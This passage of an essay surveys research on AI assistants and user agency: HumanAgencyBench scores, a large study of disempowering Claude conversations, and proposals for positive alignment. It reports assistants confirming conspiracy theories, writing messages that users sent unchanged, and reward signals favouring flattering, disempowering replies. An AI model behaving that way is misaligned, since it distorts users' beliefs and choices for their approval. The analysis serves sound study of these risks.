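*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how assistants behave when a user's control over her own life is at stake. The researchers define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action, and they test six behaviours they think support it. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of messages as imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model, o3, scored each reply by deducting points from ten. The table gives the average scores of 25 models.

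| Behaviour | What a high-scoring reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual value and acts on it | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false statement the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
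| Encourage Learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become, say, her partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 59.5 per cent for leaving decisions to users, against 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models came last on Avoid Value Manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

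The two groups of tests rely on different ideas of self-determination. In the tests of value manipulation, a user cares intensely about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to give up money or some other ordinary benefit for it. The assistant scores well if it respects her judgement and goes along with her, so by the same standard it should encourage Rawls's grass-counter. In the tests of important decisions, a user says she is too stressed to decide something like whether to leave her job, and asks the assistant to decide for her. Here the assistant scores well if it refuses, which overrides her judgement that someone else should decide.

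Both policies are defensible, since going along protects her right to live by her own values and refusing protects her exercise of judgement. Someone who cared much more about that right than about the exercise of judgement would score the assistants differently. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such things, and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

When 468 people marked 900 of the replies, agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The o3 model's marks were closer to the average person's, with agreement of 0.58. This agreement is a reason to use o3 as a marker, but it can't establish which kind of agency an assistant ought to support. Each test also contained only one message from an invented user, whereas real people can hand over their judgement gradually over hundreds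 of messages.

### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude disempowers its users in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. On their definition, an exchange disempowers a user if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with them. Since a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

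Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, received complete scripts with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged.

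Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs up. The same problem appeared in a preference model, a system that developers train to predict which replies people will like and then use to reward an assistant. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training assistants on immediate approval could therefore make them worse for users' self-determination while making users happier with them.

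These ratings could mean that people enjoy flattery and certainty but would change their minds later. Sharma and colleagues say that people may also have a robust desire to defer. A thumbs up doesn't show which explanation is right, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Later regret is somewhat better evidence. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their own intuition. They seem to have wanted the words to be their own as well as effective. But many of these messages led to rejection or a quarrel, so part of the regret was probably about the result. Users whose messages succeeded have less reason to complain, even if they wrote no more of the words themselves.

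Absence of regret is hard to interpret too. Most users who had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed went on believing them. Like Clara, whose husband talked her out of surveying, they might approve of the influence on them because it had worked so thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to actions in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements, the kind of harm a user would find hardest to notice.

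### More than one good destination

Approval, empowerment and a benchmark score may all be poor targets, but *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues against expecting a single better one. It calls for AI systems that help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, and holds that what makes a life flourish varies with culture, circumstances and stage of development. It describes an assistant's possible behaviour as a landscape with several attractors, or patterns that a system tends to settle into. It recommends that designers make sure there are many good attractors, and that they not treat well-being as one quantity to maximise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, reaches a compatible view, defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

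Laukkonen and colleagues see paternalism as the main danger of a single ideal. A system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push everyone towards a few values in the name of kindness. The researchers would let users and communities decide what the system should pursue. One person could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another could authorise one to hold her to her long-term aims.

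This gives self-determination a special position, because it governs how people choose among all the other goods. Anyone who thinks self-determination has only instrumental value will want to know why it deserves that position. Letting both individuals and communities decide also leaves open what happens when they disagree. For example, Agnes's town might choose an assistant that taught every girl to put her husband first.

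Prior authorisation partly solves the problem with thumbs-up ratings. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant in January never to write to her father for her, then in June, after a quarrel, asks it to do so. A system trained on approval would write the letter, while one that followed her standing instructions would refuse, or at least remind her of them. But she may have had a good reason to change her mind, and an assistant that always followed her earlier instructions would take that decision away from her.

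### Who wrote the clever line?

None of these projects measures achievement. The closest is the Encourage Learning test, in which an assistant loses seven of its ten points for giving a student the full answer. The test checks whether the assistant left the student something to do, but not whether she did it or how hard it was.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude some losses of achievement. By their definition, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has satellite navigation isn't disempowered, since he still knows where he is and can go where he wants. This exclusion is reasonable for a study of self-determination, but if he had wanted to cross an ocean by his own skill, he has lost something that neither their method nor a count of the harbours he can reach would detect.

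A measure of achievement would need to record who did the difficult part. Software can already collect some of the evidence. In the trial by Ellis and colleagues, the editor logged every character that people typed and every suggestion they accepted. A researcher could use such a log to calculate what share of a finished program somebody had typed herself, but that share would be a poor proxy for achievement. A programmer who typed 900 routine lines and accepted the one ingenious line from her assistant would score far higher than one who thought of the ingenious line and let the assistant type the rest.
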